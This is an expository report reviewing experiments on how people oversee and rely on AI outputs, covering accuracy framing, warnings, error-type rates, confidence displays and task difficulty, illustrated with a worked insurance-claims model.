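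A study by Hunsicker and colleagues suggests that wording can change attitudes without changing decisions. They asked 468 people to choose one of three AI systems for a hospital, an employer, a lender or a court. The systems were 75%, 85% and 95% accurate, and the more accurate ones were harder to understand. Half the participants saw accuracy rates and half saw error rates. Those who saw accuracy rates trusted their chosen system more and thought it more competent, by a little under 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The wording had no significant effect on which system people chose. Participants didn't review any outputs, so their position was closer to that of a manager buying a model than to that of the people who check its work.

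Stressing errors could also make overseers object more often without making them better at recognizing errors. *Framing and Context Effects in Visual Search Training* (Lacson, Gonzalez and Madhavan, 2008) shows how, though its training experiment varied incentives and did not involve an AI. Ninety people searched X-rays of luggage for weapons, or pictures of vegetables for fruit. One group lost 350 points per missed target and gained 50 per target found. A second group gained 350 per target found and lost 50 per missed target. The best threshold for reporting a target was the same under both schemes.

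The group with the large penalty reported targets more readily, which brought its criterion closer to the best one. But its sensitivity was lower (a d′ of 1.9 against 2.3), and it was still lower the next day, when nobody could see the points. A manager who dwells on the consequences of missed errors might likewise make checkers readier to report errors but worse at telling them from correct work.

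### General warnings

A company with no reliable figure can still warn overseers that AI makes mistakes. In their second and third experiments, Vicente and Matute warned some participants that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". All participants, warned or not, also read that such systems can help to reduce human error. The AI was now always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. After 60 samples it switched off, and participants classified 25 more without it. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI throughout.

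The table shows how often each group was right about the kind of sample the AI got wrong. For the groups that used the AI, the first column of results is the catch rate.

| Experiment | Group | People | Correct in the first 60 samples | Correct after the AI was off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second | Warned, with AI | 100 | 83% | 87% |
| Second | Not warned, with AI | 98 | 71% | 73% |
| Third | Warned, with AI | 81 | 68% | 85% |
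| Third | Not warned, with AI | 84 | 65% | 76% |
| Third | Warned, no AI | 78 | 96% | 94% |

In the second experiment, warned participants made significantly fewer mistakes on these samples. The third experiment repeated the warning with the same kind of AI error, but the difference was small and not significant. Combining the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a benefit of about 9 percentage points (95% interval: about 1 to 16). The warning probably helps a little in this task.

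The warning did not come close to undoing the harm from the AI's errors. In the third experiment, people with no AI misclassified 4% of these samples, while warned people with the AI misclassified 32%. The AI helped with the mirror-image samples, where the error rate was 13% for people alone and 5% for warned people with the AI. Over all 60 samples, though, people made about half as many mistakes alone as they did with the AI, warned or not.

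Vicente and Matute also conclude that the warning kept people from repeating the AI's mistake once the AI was off. In the third experiment, this conclusion has the same weakness as the claim about error wording. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

Vicente and Matute acknowledge that the task was so easy that nobody needed an AI for it. That makes the results more worrying in one way, because people accepted errors they could easily have seen. But it also means a warning only had to get people to look. A reminder to be careful may help less in work where errors are hard to recognize even after a careful check.

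The strength of a warning seems to matter. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) had people with no medical training search mammograms for cancer, using software that drew a red box around suspicious areas. When an image contained a growth, the box marked it 60% of the time, marked the wrong place 20% of the time, and was absent the other 20%. In the first experiment, 40 people read either that the software could help them or that it could make them miss a cancer when it was wrong. The two groups performed alike.

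The second experiment used a stronger warning and told participants to ignore the software. They then missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, reported fewer cancers that were not there, and still benefited when the box was right. Because the warning and the instruction came together, it isn't clear which of them worked.

Half of the images in both of these experiments contained a growth, compared with only one in ten in the third. There, the strong message again reduced false reports of cancer, but it no longer reduced the number of cancers people missed. A reviewer whose model is 95% accurate faces an error in only one in twenty outputs, so this result should concern her manager most. It also fits the low-prevalence effect in section 4, which many attempts have failed to reduce.

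Warnings do harm if they make people reject good outputs. Vicente and Matute's participants rarely did this, but they could see the right answer for themselves. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Making the percentage easier to understand

Perhaps people misuse accuracy figures because percentages mean little to them. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this with analogies that compared the figure to something people already know. Participants decided on loan applications, saw the advice of an AI that was 75% accurate, and could then change their decisions. In the first study, 281 people saw either no accuracy figure, the figure alone, or the figure with an analogy. In the second, each of 248 people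 saw analogies from several areas of life, in case the first result had depended on how familiar a particular comparison was.

Analogies could make the figure easier to understand, and good ones slightly raised people's trust in the AI. But they did not help people, even those less comfortable with numbers, to follow the AI when it was right and rely on their own judgment when it was wrong.

He et al. suspect that participants understood the AI's accuracy well enough but overestimated their own. If so, rewording the AI's figure would not solve the problem, because how much people should defer to the AI depends on their own accuracy as well as the AI's.

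### Separate figures for each kind of error

All of these wordings leave the overseer with one overall figure at most. A statement that separates the kinds of error gives her new information. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, 70 people looked for mines in sonar images while an automated system drew a box wherever it detected one. Half of the images contained a mine. The system was right about 83% of the images in both of its settings, but it made different mistakes:

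| Setting | Mines missed | False alarms in images without a mine | Alerts that were right | Silences that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious about alerts | 22% | 12% | 87% | 80% |
| Quick to alert | 10% | 24% | 79% | 88% |

A checker who knows the figures in the last two columns should be more doubtful of the absence of an alert in the first setting, and of alerts in the second. If she knew only the overall figure of 83%, she would have no reason to work differently in the two settings.

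The experiment tested something less complete than this. Half of the participants read the system's false alarm rate, 12% or 24%. They learned about misses only in words, from a line about whether the system might detect fewer or more mines. (The script as printed pairs the higher false alarm rate with *fewer* detections, which is backward and probably a misprint.)

The informed participants trusted the system more. They were about equally ready to report a mine in both settings, while the uninformed ones were readier to do so in the setting where the system reported mines more readily. But the information had no significant effect on how well people told images with mines from images without them. Their accuracy with the system was 81% or 82%, slightly below the system's 83% and the 84% they achieved without it after some practice. The study suggests that future research should tell operators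 what share of alerts are right.

The insurance model in section 2 shows how an overseer could use that kind of figure. Out of 1,000 claims, 16 of its 800 approvals and 34 of its 200 denials are wrong. Suppose, as in that section, that checking a claim takes six minutes, checks find 80% of errors, and each error found saves 300 minutes. A reviewer who knows only the 5% error rate checks every claim, which takes 6,000 minutes and saves 12,000.

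If she knows the two rates separately, she can work out that checking a denial saves about 41 minutes on average, while checking an approval saves 4.8 minutes, less than the six minutes the check takes. By checking only the denials, she spends 1,200 minutes to save 8,160. This gives the company a net saving 960 minutes larger than if she checked everything, with a fifth of the checking, but it lets all 16 wrong approvals through. If a wrong approval took twice as long to sort out as a wrong denial, checking approvals would be worthwhile too, so a briefing with separate error rates should also give the time needed to sort out each kind of error.

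These rates depend on the mix of claims. Of the 1,000 claims, 182 deserve denial, and the model wrongly approves 9% of them. It wrongly denies 4% of the other 818, so 17% of its denials are wrong. If only 50 claims in 1,000 deserved denial and the 9% and 4% stayed the same, 46% of its denials would be wrong. The share of wrong denials is the more useful figure for a reviewer checking a denial, but the company has to recalculate it from the 9% and 4% figures whenever the mix changes.

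People checking a model's work often benefit most from knowing where its errors are. Vicente and Matute's participants read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, which implies that the AI had an 80% chance of being right on any sample. But it was always wrong on the samples with 40% dark cells. A warning that identified those samples would have let participants catch every error. Developers seldom know a model's weaknesses this precisely, but they may know that it does worse on, say, handwritten forms.

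People do not always act on a weakness they know about. Vicente and Matute describe a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which people read about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error but still followed its wrong recommendations. The university students in section 4 relied on an aid more after learning why it might err.

### Sample statements for one model

The manager could describe the insurance model in any of these ways. The failure in the last row is invented, and the other rows are based on the figures above or on the kinds of message that researchers have tested.

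| Statement | What a reviewer can do with it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The model is right about 95% of claims." | Compare the model's accuracy with her own | High figures raise acceptance. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, "80% correct" did not significantly reduce missed errors compared with no figure. |
| "The model is wrong about 5% of claims." | The same, though a change from 5% to 10% is easier to recognize as a doubling | "20% wrong" reduced missed errors in one block compared with no figure, but not significantly compared with "80% correct". |
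| "Expect about 5 wrong decisions in every 100." | Compare the number of errors she finds with the number she should expect | Septiari and Goedono found less acceptance with "incorrect in 2 out of 10" than with "correct in 8 out of 10". They measured acceptance, not error detection. |
| "AI systems can be biased and make mistakes." | Nothing specific to this model | More errors caught in one experiment and no significant effect in the next. A mild warning had no effect in Kunar and Watson's study. |
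| "This model will lead you to miss errors. Ignore its decision and read the file yourself." | Follow a clear instruction, but lose most of the time the model would save | Fewer missed cancers when targets were common, but not when they were rare. |
| "The model is like a bus that runs late one working day a month." | Picture an error rate of about 1 in 20 | Analogies made a 75% figure easier to understand but did not improve reliance in He and colleagues' studies. |
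| "About 1 in 50 of the model's approvals is wrong, and about 1 in 6 of its denials." | Decide which decisions to check | The arithmetic favors it, but none of these experiments tested it. |
| "The model wrongly denies 4% of valid claims and wrongly approves 9% of invalid ones." | Work out the error rates for a different mix of claims | Stating the false alarm rate raised trust and steadied the criterion in the mine-detection study, without improving sensitivity. |
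| "Most wrong approvals involve handwritten repair bills." | Pick out the files most likely to contain an error | People told about an AI's limitations still followed its wrong advice in Vered and colleagues' study. |

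## Adding a confidence level to each output

If the insurance reviewer knows only that the model is right 90% of the time, she can expect about one wrong decision in ten but can't tell which. A confidence level is an estimate of the chance that a single output is right. If the model gives one approval a confidence level of 99% and the next 60%, she can spend her time on the second.

Many models can produce a numerical confidence level. A classifier usually computes a probability for each possible answer, and the probability of the answer it picks can serve as its confidence level. These raw scores are often too high, but developers can adjust them to match how often the model is right on cases outside its training data.

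### What makes a confidence level useful

To be useful, confidence levels have to be calibrated, meaning that outputs with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and they also have to be lower on wrong outputs than on right ones. A model that is right 90% of the time and gives every output 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer learns only its overall accuracy, which she could have read in the briefing.

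Each of the four models below produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The last two columns describe the overseer from section 2, who has a d′ of 1.5 and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. She sets her threshold for each output based on its stated confidence.

| Model | Confidence given | Wrong outputs at the higher level | Wrong outputs at the lower level | Errors caught | False alarms |
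| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% for all 1,000 | 100 (only one level) | n/a | 24 | 12 |
| B | 95% for 800, 70% for 200 | 40 | 60 | 39 | 16 |
| C | 99% for 800, 54% for 200 | 8 | 92 | 68 | 21 |
| D | 99% for 800, 54% for 200 | 80 | 20 | 16 | 35 |

She is equally good at recognizing errors in all four rows. With model C she catches nearly three times as many errors as with model A, because a modest sign of trouble is enough for her to object to an output labeled with 54% confidence.

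Model D gives the same confidence levels as model C, but they are unrelated to which outputs are wrong. Its average confidence is 90%, the same as its accuracy, so comparing the two averages would not reveal the problem. An overseer who believes the confidence levels catches fewer errors than she would without them. Her misses and false alarms add up to about 120, more than the 100 mistakes she would have made by accepting everything.

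The *expected calibration error* is a common test for this kind of failure. It groups outputs by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Model D has gaps of 9 points for 800 outputs and 36 points for 200, so its calibration error is 14.4 points. The other three models score zero, including model A, so reporting only this number does not show that the confidence levels help an overseer.

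### Confident human advisors

Psychologists studied confidence in human advisors long before anyone displayed it next to a model's predictions. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, a doctoral thesis by Woo (2025), lists several experiments in which people were more likely to take advice from confident advisors, including one by Sniezek and Van Swol (2001). In that experiment, relying on confident advisors may have helped the people receiving advice, because the advisors expressed the confidence they really felt, tended to be more confident when they were right, and earned a reward when the person they advised was right.

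People also favor overconfident advisors. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. In the third, the advisor's confidence also affected how many correct predictions students thought the advisor had made. Price and Stone call this the *confidence heuristic*, in which people assume that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often.

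When that assumption is wrong, the effect depends heavily on whether people find out. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied advisors' confidence and accuracy independently. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, spreading their bets over ten-pound ranges. They then received one range from an advisor who, they were told, had seen a full-body picture. Confident advisors were 95% sure on average and unconfident ones 30%. Accurate advisors were right about five photographs in a row, and inaccurate ones were wrong about all five.

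In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of those photographs. The weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and confidence made no significant difference. Participants rated the confident but inaccurate advisors as the least credible, below the inaccurate advisors who had said they were unsure.

The second study, with 377 people, varied the feedback. Without feedback, the weight of advice was 0.93 for confident advisors and 0.60 for unconfident ones, and the advisor's accuracy had no detectable effect on it. A third of the participants could use a lottery ticket to buy feedback on their advisor for the next photograph (they could earn at most two tickets per photograph). Those with a confident advisor bought it 0.63 times out of five on average, compared with 1.58 times for those with an unconfident one, so they were less likely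 to discover if their advisor's confidence was misplaced.

Buying less feedback on a confident advisor is reasonable if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, because a check is then less likely to change anything. The participants' mistake, if they made one, was to assume that confidence was a good guide when nothing they had seen supported this.

### Learning whether confidence is justified

Overseers often get no feedback, but they may still be able to judge an advisor by comparing the advice with their own answers. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) tested this by asking 46 people which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. Participants were right about 71% of the time on their own. After answering, they heard one of four virtual advisors, who said either "I'm sure" or "I think", and could then revise their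 answer.

Two of the advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. At each accuracy level, one advisor was always right when sure, while the other sounded sure regardless of whether the answer was right. All four sounded sure equally often. Participants rated the more accurate advisors and the calibrated advisors as more competent, and were influenced more by their advice. These effects did not differ detectably between people who got feedback on every answer and people who got none. However, each group had only 23 people, and among those without feedback, the effects on competence ratings were not clearly significant on their own.

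An advisor's overall accuracy can be a poor measure of its usefulness. The calibrated advisor with 60% accuracy was always right when sure, but right only one time in five when unsure. A judge who had worked this out could have been right 90% of the time by following the advisor when it was sure and doing the opposite when it was unsure. This would not have worked with the calibrated advisor with 80% accuracy, whose unsure answers were still right more often than not.

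In the first experiment, the advisors' errors were independent of the participants'. The second experiment, also with 46 people, removed this independence. The advisors were again 80% or 60% accurate, but they also differed in how often they agreed with the participant's first answer. Without feedback, participants rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy still affected how much the advice influenced participants, though less than agreement did.

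Pescetelli and Yeung explain this as a sensible method that fails when errors are shared. In the section 2 example, where the overseer is right 75% of the time and the model 90%, the two agree on 70% of cases if their errors are independent. Doubling the share of cases where both are wrong raises agreement to 75%, so the model seems more accurate to her even though its accuracy has not changed. In some of the cases where both are wrong, she is also sure of her answer, and a confident output that matches it gives her no reason to look again.

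### Confidence next to an AI's predictions

An AI's overseer may see a confidence level for each prediction as well as an overall accuracy figure. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, tested how people combine the two, using the speed-dating task from Yin and colleagues' experiments. The 1,224 participants read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate. Each prediction came with a confidence score, always between 0.5 and 0.8 for half the participants and between 0.8 and 1 for the rest. After judging twenty dates, participants learned that the model had been right on 55% or 95% of them, then judged twenty more.

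The scores clearly affected what people believed. Among people whose model was right 55% of the time, those who saw high scores rated its predictions 7.2 percentage points more likely to be correct than those who saw low scores for the same predictions. But they were not reliably more willing to switch to the model's predictions. The table gives the effects on belief and switching over the second twenty dates, when everyone saw identical predictions. The effects are in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

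| What differed between groups | Belief that predictions were correct | Switch fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence scores (low or high) | 0.56 | No reliable effect |
| Stated accuracy (60% or 90%) | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy (55% or 95%) | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only the model's estimate. They also point out that participants reported their belief on the same 0-to-1 scale as the confidence score, so the score may have anchored an answer that had little to do with what they did next.

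The experiment is weaker evidence about the value of confidence levels than it seems. Each participant saw scores that were all low or all high, so the experiment compared general levels of confidence. It did not test whether people were more willing to follow a model's confident predictions than its doubtful ones, which is what the reviewer would need to do with model C. A 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues did vary confidence from case to case, and people trusted the model more when its confidence was high. This did not make their decisions more accurate, according to *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024).

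Displaying confidence can also make final decisions worse. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people identify objects in noisy images, first alone and then with one of three classifiers. One classifier was worse than people at the task, one about as good, and one better. Some participants saw only the classifier's best guess. Others saw all sixteen possible answers, shaded a darker green the more confident the classifier was in each. Everyone learned the right answer after each image.

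Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, that is a gain of about three percentage points or a loss of about six. People with the worst classifier also changed their answers more often when they could see its confidence, while people with the best one changed theirs less often.

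Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration caused the harm, since the worst classifier also had the largest calibration error, but they acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate calibration from accuracy. The display may also have caused it, because it showed the classifier's second and third choices along with its confidence, which gave people more answers to switch to. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, and the analysis does not appear to allow for differences between individuals, so the reported significance levels overstate how certain the effects are.

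### Calibrated confidence as a frequency

Cao and colleagues tested whether people would make better use of an AI's confidence level if it was calibrated and easier to understand. Fifty people without medical training looked at 15 images of skin lesions, three of them cancerous, and decided whether each was benign. They then saw the prediction of an AI that was right in 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence level, one saw the AI's raw score ("AI Confidence: 82"), and one saw a calibrated score. The fourth group saw the calibrated score as a frequency, for example that in 100 samples like this one, the AI would predict 72 to be benign and be right about 51 of them.

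Calibration lowered the AI's average confidence on these images from 88% to 80%, which matched its accuracy. People who saw frequencies switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher. In the other groups, including the one that saw calibrated percentages, switching had no detectable relationship to confidence. This favors frequencies, although people did not report understanding the frequency sentence better. The sentence was also awkward, because images just like the one shown would presumably all get the same prediction.

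No display reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and the participant had been right, participants gave up their correct answer in 8 of 18 cases with no confidence level, 12 of 24 with the raw score, 14 of 23 with the calibrated score and 12 of 21 with the frequency. These counts are too small to rank the displays, but the total is 46 of 86, or 53%. When the AI was right and the participant had been wrong, participants switched in 154 of 289 cases, also 53%. Overall, participants were no more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one.

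The AI's confidence would not have helped the participants much. Its three errors had raw confidence scores of 94%, 82% and 64%. The error at 94% was a cancer that the AI classified as benign, and 43 of the 50 participants had recognized the cancer before they saw the AI's answer. Similarly, 37 had been right about the image at 82%, but only 6 about the one at 64%. So 80 of the 86 correct answers that the AI contradicted were on images where its confidence was high. A participant who learned to follow confident predictions, as the frequency group did, would have been more likely to give up a correct diagnosis of cancer.

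### Confidence in a language model's wording

A language model that answers in prose usually expresses confidence through its choice of words. A reviewer will probably think the model is more likely to be right if it writes that a policy "clearly excludes" a claim than if it writes that the policy "may exclude" the claim. Unless the developer has adjusted the model so that its wording matches its accuracy, these phrases may not reflect how often such answers are right.

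*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' internal confidence. When people read the models' usual explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of the answers and were worse than the models' internal confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations were no more accurate, but they made people more confident. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the models' internal confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence therefore contained some information about likely errors that readers could not get from the usual explanations.

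Expressions of doubt can also change whether people accept an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, as in the title, participants agreed with them less and gave more correct answers. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed the improvement to less over-reliance on wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

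People do not always dislike hedging. Woo describes a series of studies by Gaertig and Simmons in which people predicting stock prices and the results of sports games were not averse to advice that gave a range or used cautious language. But Woo's own experiments suggest that unnecessary hedging has a drawback. When the available information was clear but an advisor sounded unsure, people often became less confident in their own answer, even though the advisor agreed with it. A model that hedges every answer is no more useful than model A in the table, and it may also make reviewers doubt their correct decisions.

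### Confidently wrong outputs

Few of these experiments measured how many errors people caught while checking a model's work. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few that did. Its 130 participants monitored a model that labeled pictures of animals as cats or dogs. In each round they had 18 seconds to correct the labels on 15 pictures, five of which were mislabeled. A yellow border marked low confidence and a green one high confidence, and all five mislabeled pictures had yellow borders.

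Half of the participants saw errors in which the model had confused cats and dogs. The others saw errors on squirrels and other animals that the model had never learned to classify. The second group corrected fewer errors, although the border gave both groups the same warning. They also responded faster and felt that they understood better how the model worked. The reason they caught fewer errors is unclear, but the result shows that a feeling of understanding is no evidence that people are catching more errors. Because every participant saw the borders, the experiment does not show how much the borders helped.

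Harris and colleagues summarize earlier studies by overlapping teams. In those studies, people did the task better with a model that reported low confidence on its errors than with one that reported high confidence on everything. They did worst with a model with low accuracy and high confidence.

A model can be confident and wrong when given an input unlike its training data. A conventional classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to divide its probability between them, so it can put nearly all of it on "cat" when shown a squirrel. The insurance model could similarly be very confident about a kind of claim that did not exist when the developer trained it. Checking its calibration on old claims would not reveal this, because none of them were of the new kind.

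A wrong output given with high confidence is especially dangerous because people can check it less carefully and also need stronger evidence before they object. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, because they overestimated the precision of their own information. People can therefore rely too little on a model overall and still check its most confident outputs too little.

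With model C, the overseer can reasonably neglect the outputs with 99% confidence, since only 8 of the 800 are wrong. The overseer in the table almost never catches those eight, and the company may accept that if a missed error does little harm. With model D, she neglects 80 errors for the same reason, because she can't tell the two models apart from what is on her screen.

The company can tell them apart by having someone check a random sample of the high-confidence outputs against the full files, without seeing the confidence levels. If 10% of them are wrong, as with model D, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 26%. A single error in 30 would be a reason to check more outputs, though not proof that the labels are useless. Confirming that the error rate is below 1% would take a much larger sample, like the audit that Lijo calculated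 in section 2. The company would also have to sample new kinds of claim separately, because a rare kind might not appear in the random sample.

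## Allowing for task difficulty and the overseer's own skill

A company can state its model's accuracy separately for different kinds of work, even if the model gives no trustworthy confidence levels. A single figure is an average across tasks, so an overseer who relies on it may defer to the model on the tasks it does worst. The overseer's own accuracy also varies between tasks, and people often misjudge their own. Most of the evidence concerns how readily people accept advice. The main exception is a study of quiz players, which also counted how often they switched from right answers to wrong ones.

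### One figure for easy and hard work

Suppose the insurance model judges 98% of easy claims and 58% of hard ones correctly, and 80% of claims are easy. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, and the briefing gives only that figure. Working alone, the reviewer judges 70% of the hard claims correctly.

When she and the model disagree about a hard claim, she is more likely to be right. If their errors are independent, the formula from section 2 implies that the model is right in 37% of those disagreements. If she used the 90% from her briefing instead of the 58%, she would get 79% and switch to the model's answer.

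On a typical hard claim, she is about 70% sure of her own answer. This is well below the stated 90%, so she would defer under the rule in section 2. She would be applying the rule correctly, but the 90% figure does not fit that claim.

Suppose she is also right about 90% of the easy claims. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims under four ways of settling disagreements.

| Whose answer she uses | Easy claims right (of 800) | Hard claims right (of 200) | All claims right | Model's errors caught (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected |
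| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the model's | 784 | 116 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Always her own | 720 | 140 | 860 | 73 | 113 |
| The model's on easy claims, her own on hard ones | 784 | 140 | 924 | 59 | 35 |
| Her own on easy claims, the model's on hard ones | 720 | 116 | 836 | 14 | 78 |

With two figures instead of one, she could follow the third row and catch 59 errors while getting more claims right than the model does. The fourth row is the worst, but it may be the most natural, since people tend to want help with hard problems and feel able to handle easy ones themselves.

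### Taking more advice on hard tasks

The best-known evidence for that tendency comes from Gino and Moore, who reported that people gave advice too much weight on hard tasks and too little on easy ones (*Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice*, 2006 working paper, published as a journal article in 2007).

*The joint influence of Task Difficulty and Performance Feedback on Advice Utilization* (Wulf, 2020) describes two experiments in which participants guessed people's weights from photographs, some of which Gino and Moore had blurred to make the task harder. After each guess, participants saw the same photograph again and could revise their answer using the guess of a randomly chosen earlier participant. In the first experiment this advice appeared automatically, and in the second they had to press a button to see it. Participants earned $10 for taking part and could win up to $20 more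 for accuracy.

In both experiments, participants gave more weight to the advice when the photograph was blurred. Across all photographs, the weight of advice was 0.59 in the first experiment (25 people) and 0.52 in the second (40 people), according to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022). Both weights are high for advice from a peer, which usually gets about 0.3.

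Gino and Moore argued that difficulty should not have changed the weight given to advice. The best weight depends on the ratio between the judge's errors and the advisor's, and blurring a photograph increases both. If each has a standard deviation of 10 pounds with clear photographs and 20 with blurred ones, the best weight is 0.5 either way. But the judge notices her own difficulty more than the advisor's. If she realizes her standard deviation has doubled but assumes the advisor's is still 10, she will give the advice a weight of 400/500, or 0.8.

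This explanation fits a wider pattern in how people judge themselves. Wulf describes work by Moore and others that found that on hard tasks people overestimate how well they did but rank themselves too low compared with others. On easy tasks they do the reverse.

These two mistakes have opposite effects on an overseer who has an accuracy figure for the model. If she compares herself with the model only by feel, a hard claim may make her think the model is doing better than she is. If she compares her own estimated accuracy with a stated 90%, overestimating her performance on hard claims makes her more likely to keep her answer. No experiment here tested which mistake has the larger effect when people have a figure.

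Gino and Moore's result is in doubt. In November 2024, Moore commented on *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report who collected the data for their joint papers. He wrote that he believed Gino had collected, entered and analyzed the data, and that he had never had access to the raw data. He added that a replication had failed to confirm the results and that he was unsure what to think about the paper's claims. It would be unwise to design a briefing around this experiment.

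Separate evidence supports a weaker claim, that people take more advice when they know less. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects. They divided 100% confidence among the four answers, saw a GPT-3.5 model's answer, and could then revise the split. Zhang measured the weight they gave the advice as the fraction of the remaining distance to 100% that they moved. A student who raised the recommended answer from 40% to 70% had moved 30 of the 60 points available, for a weight of 0.5.

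Students gave the advice only about 6 percentage points more weight on topics they were uncomfortable with than on topics they were comfortable with (95% interval: 2 to 10). Zhang calculates that they underweighted the advice by more than half overall and would have scored better by trusting it more.

Students also misjudged the model's accuracy by a significant margin on 11 of the 25 topics. They knew their own weak subjects but often not the model's. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so its particular strengths no longer matter, but students might well have as much trouble guessing the strengths of a new model.

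### Overrating one's own skill

If the reviewer thinks she is right about 99% of easy claims when the true figure is 90%, she will keep her own answers there even if her briefing correctly gives the model's accuracy as 98%. She then gets 720 of the 800 right instead of 784. Overrating herself on the hard claims does no harm, because she should keep her own answers there anyway.

Several experiments suggest that such overrating is common. Participants in the lie-detection study in section 3 were much more confident in their picks than their results justified. In *Ignoring Good Advice*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) had 1,503 people complete tasks and then choose whether to submit their own score or a high-scoring adviser's. About 25% of the time, people submitted their own score when the adviser's was higher, which cost them money.

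They did this more often when the adviser had been more skillful than when the adviser had been luckier. We would expect this if people overrate their skill, since they have less reason to overrate their luck. They may also have disliked admitting that someone else was better. If so, telling an overseer her true accuracy might not be enough to change her behavior.

Skilled people can make this mistake too. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in nine teams with AI teammates. The 16 AI agents' accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI agents' answers, confidence levels and explanations, and then gave its final answer.

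In 1,440 such decisions, teams working with the AI agents did better than either the teams or the agents did alone. Gor and colleagues found that the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time. The agents' confidence levels were little help. When the people and the AI disagreed, choosing the more confident answer did about as well as chance.

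Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AI teammates had given the same wrong answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and report that the most skilled teams were especially prone to it, because they were overconfident in their first answers.

The 64.5% is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. In these cases, a team and one AI agreed on an answer and only the other AI disagreed. Keeping the answer in that situation is often reasonable, but the figure covers only the times the answer was wrong. A team that always sided with the majority would have scored 100%, even if the majority was usually right. Showing bias would also require knowing how often teams were right when they kept an answer that one AI shared and the other disputed.

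### Experts and lay people

Expert overseers should defer less than lay people if they are more accurate, and in some studies experts do defer less. In the forecasts from section 1, which are among the data sets Bailey and colleagues collected, US national security professionals gave advice an average weight of 0.24, compared with 0.33 for lay participants. In a 2020 study by Ribeiro and colleagues about launching a product, the average weight was 0.23 for 137 Brazilian professionals and 0.36 for 347 online workers, though some of that gap may come from comparing people in different circumstances. But in stock forecasting experiments by Önkal and colleagues, 82 professionals gave advice a weight of 0.35, within the range for three groups of students (0.27 to 0.42).

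These weights don't show whether the professionals were right to discount the advice. In the national security case, discounting it made them less accurate. A profession's general expertise may also poorly predict how accurate its members are on a particular kind of question.

People respond sensibly to differences in experience when they can see them. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, trained judges to a low, medium or high level on a task. Judges took more advice from advisors who were more experienced than they were, and took more still as the gap in experience widened.

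Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely. This can also be good policy for numerical estimates, because even a less accurate advisor's estimate usually deserves some weight. But a judge can't move partway toward the advice on a yes-or-no decision, so an expert who sometimes defers out of politeness will get more of these decisions wrong.

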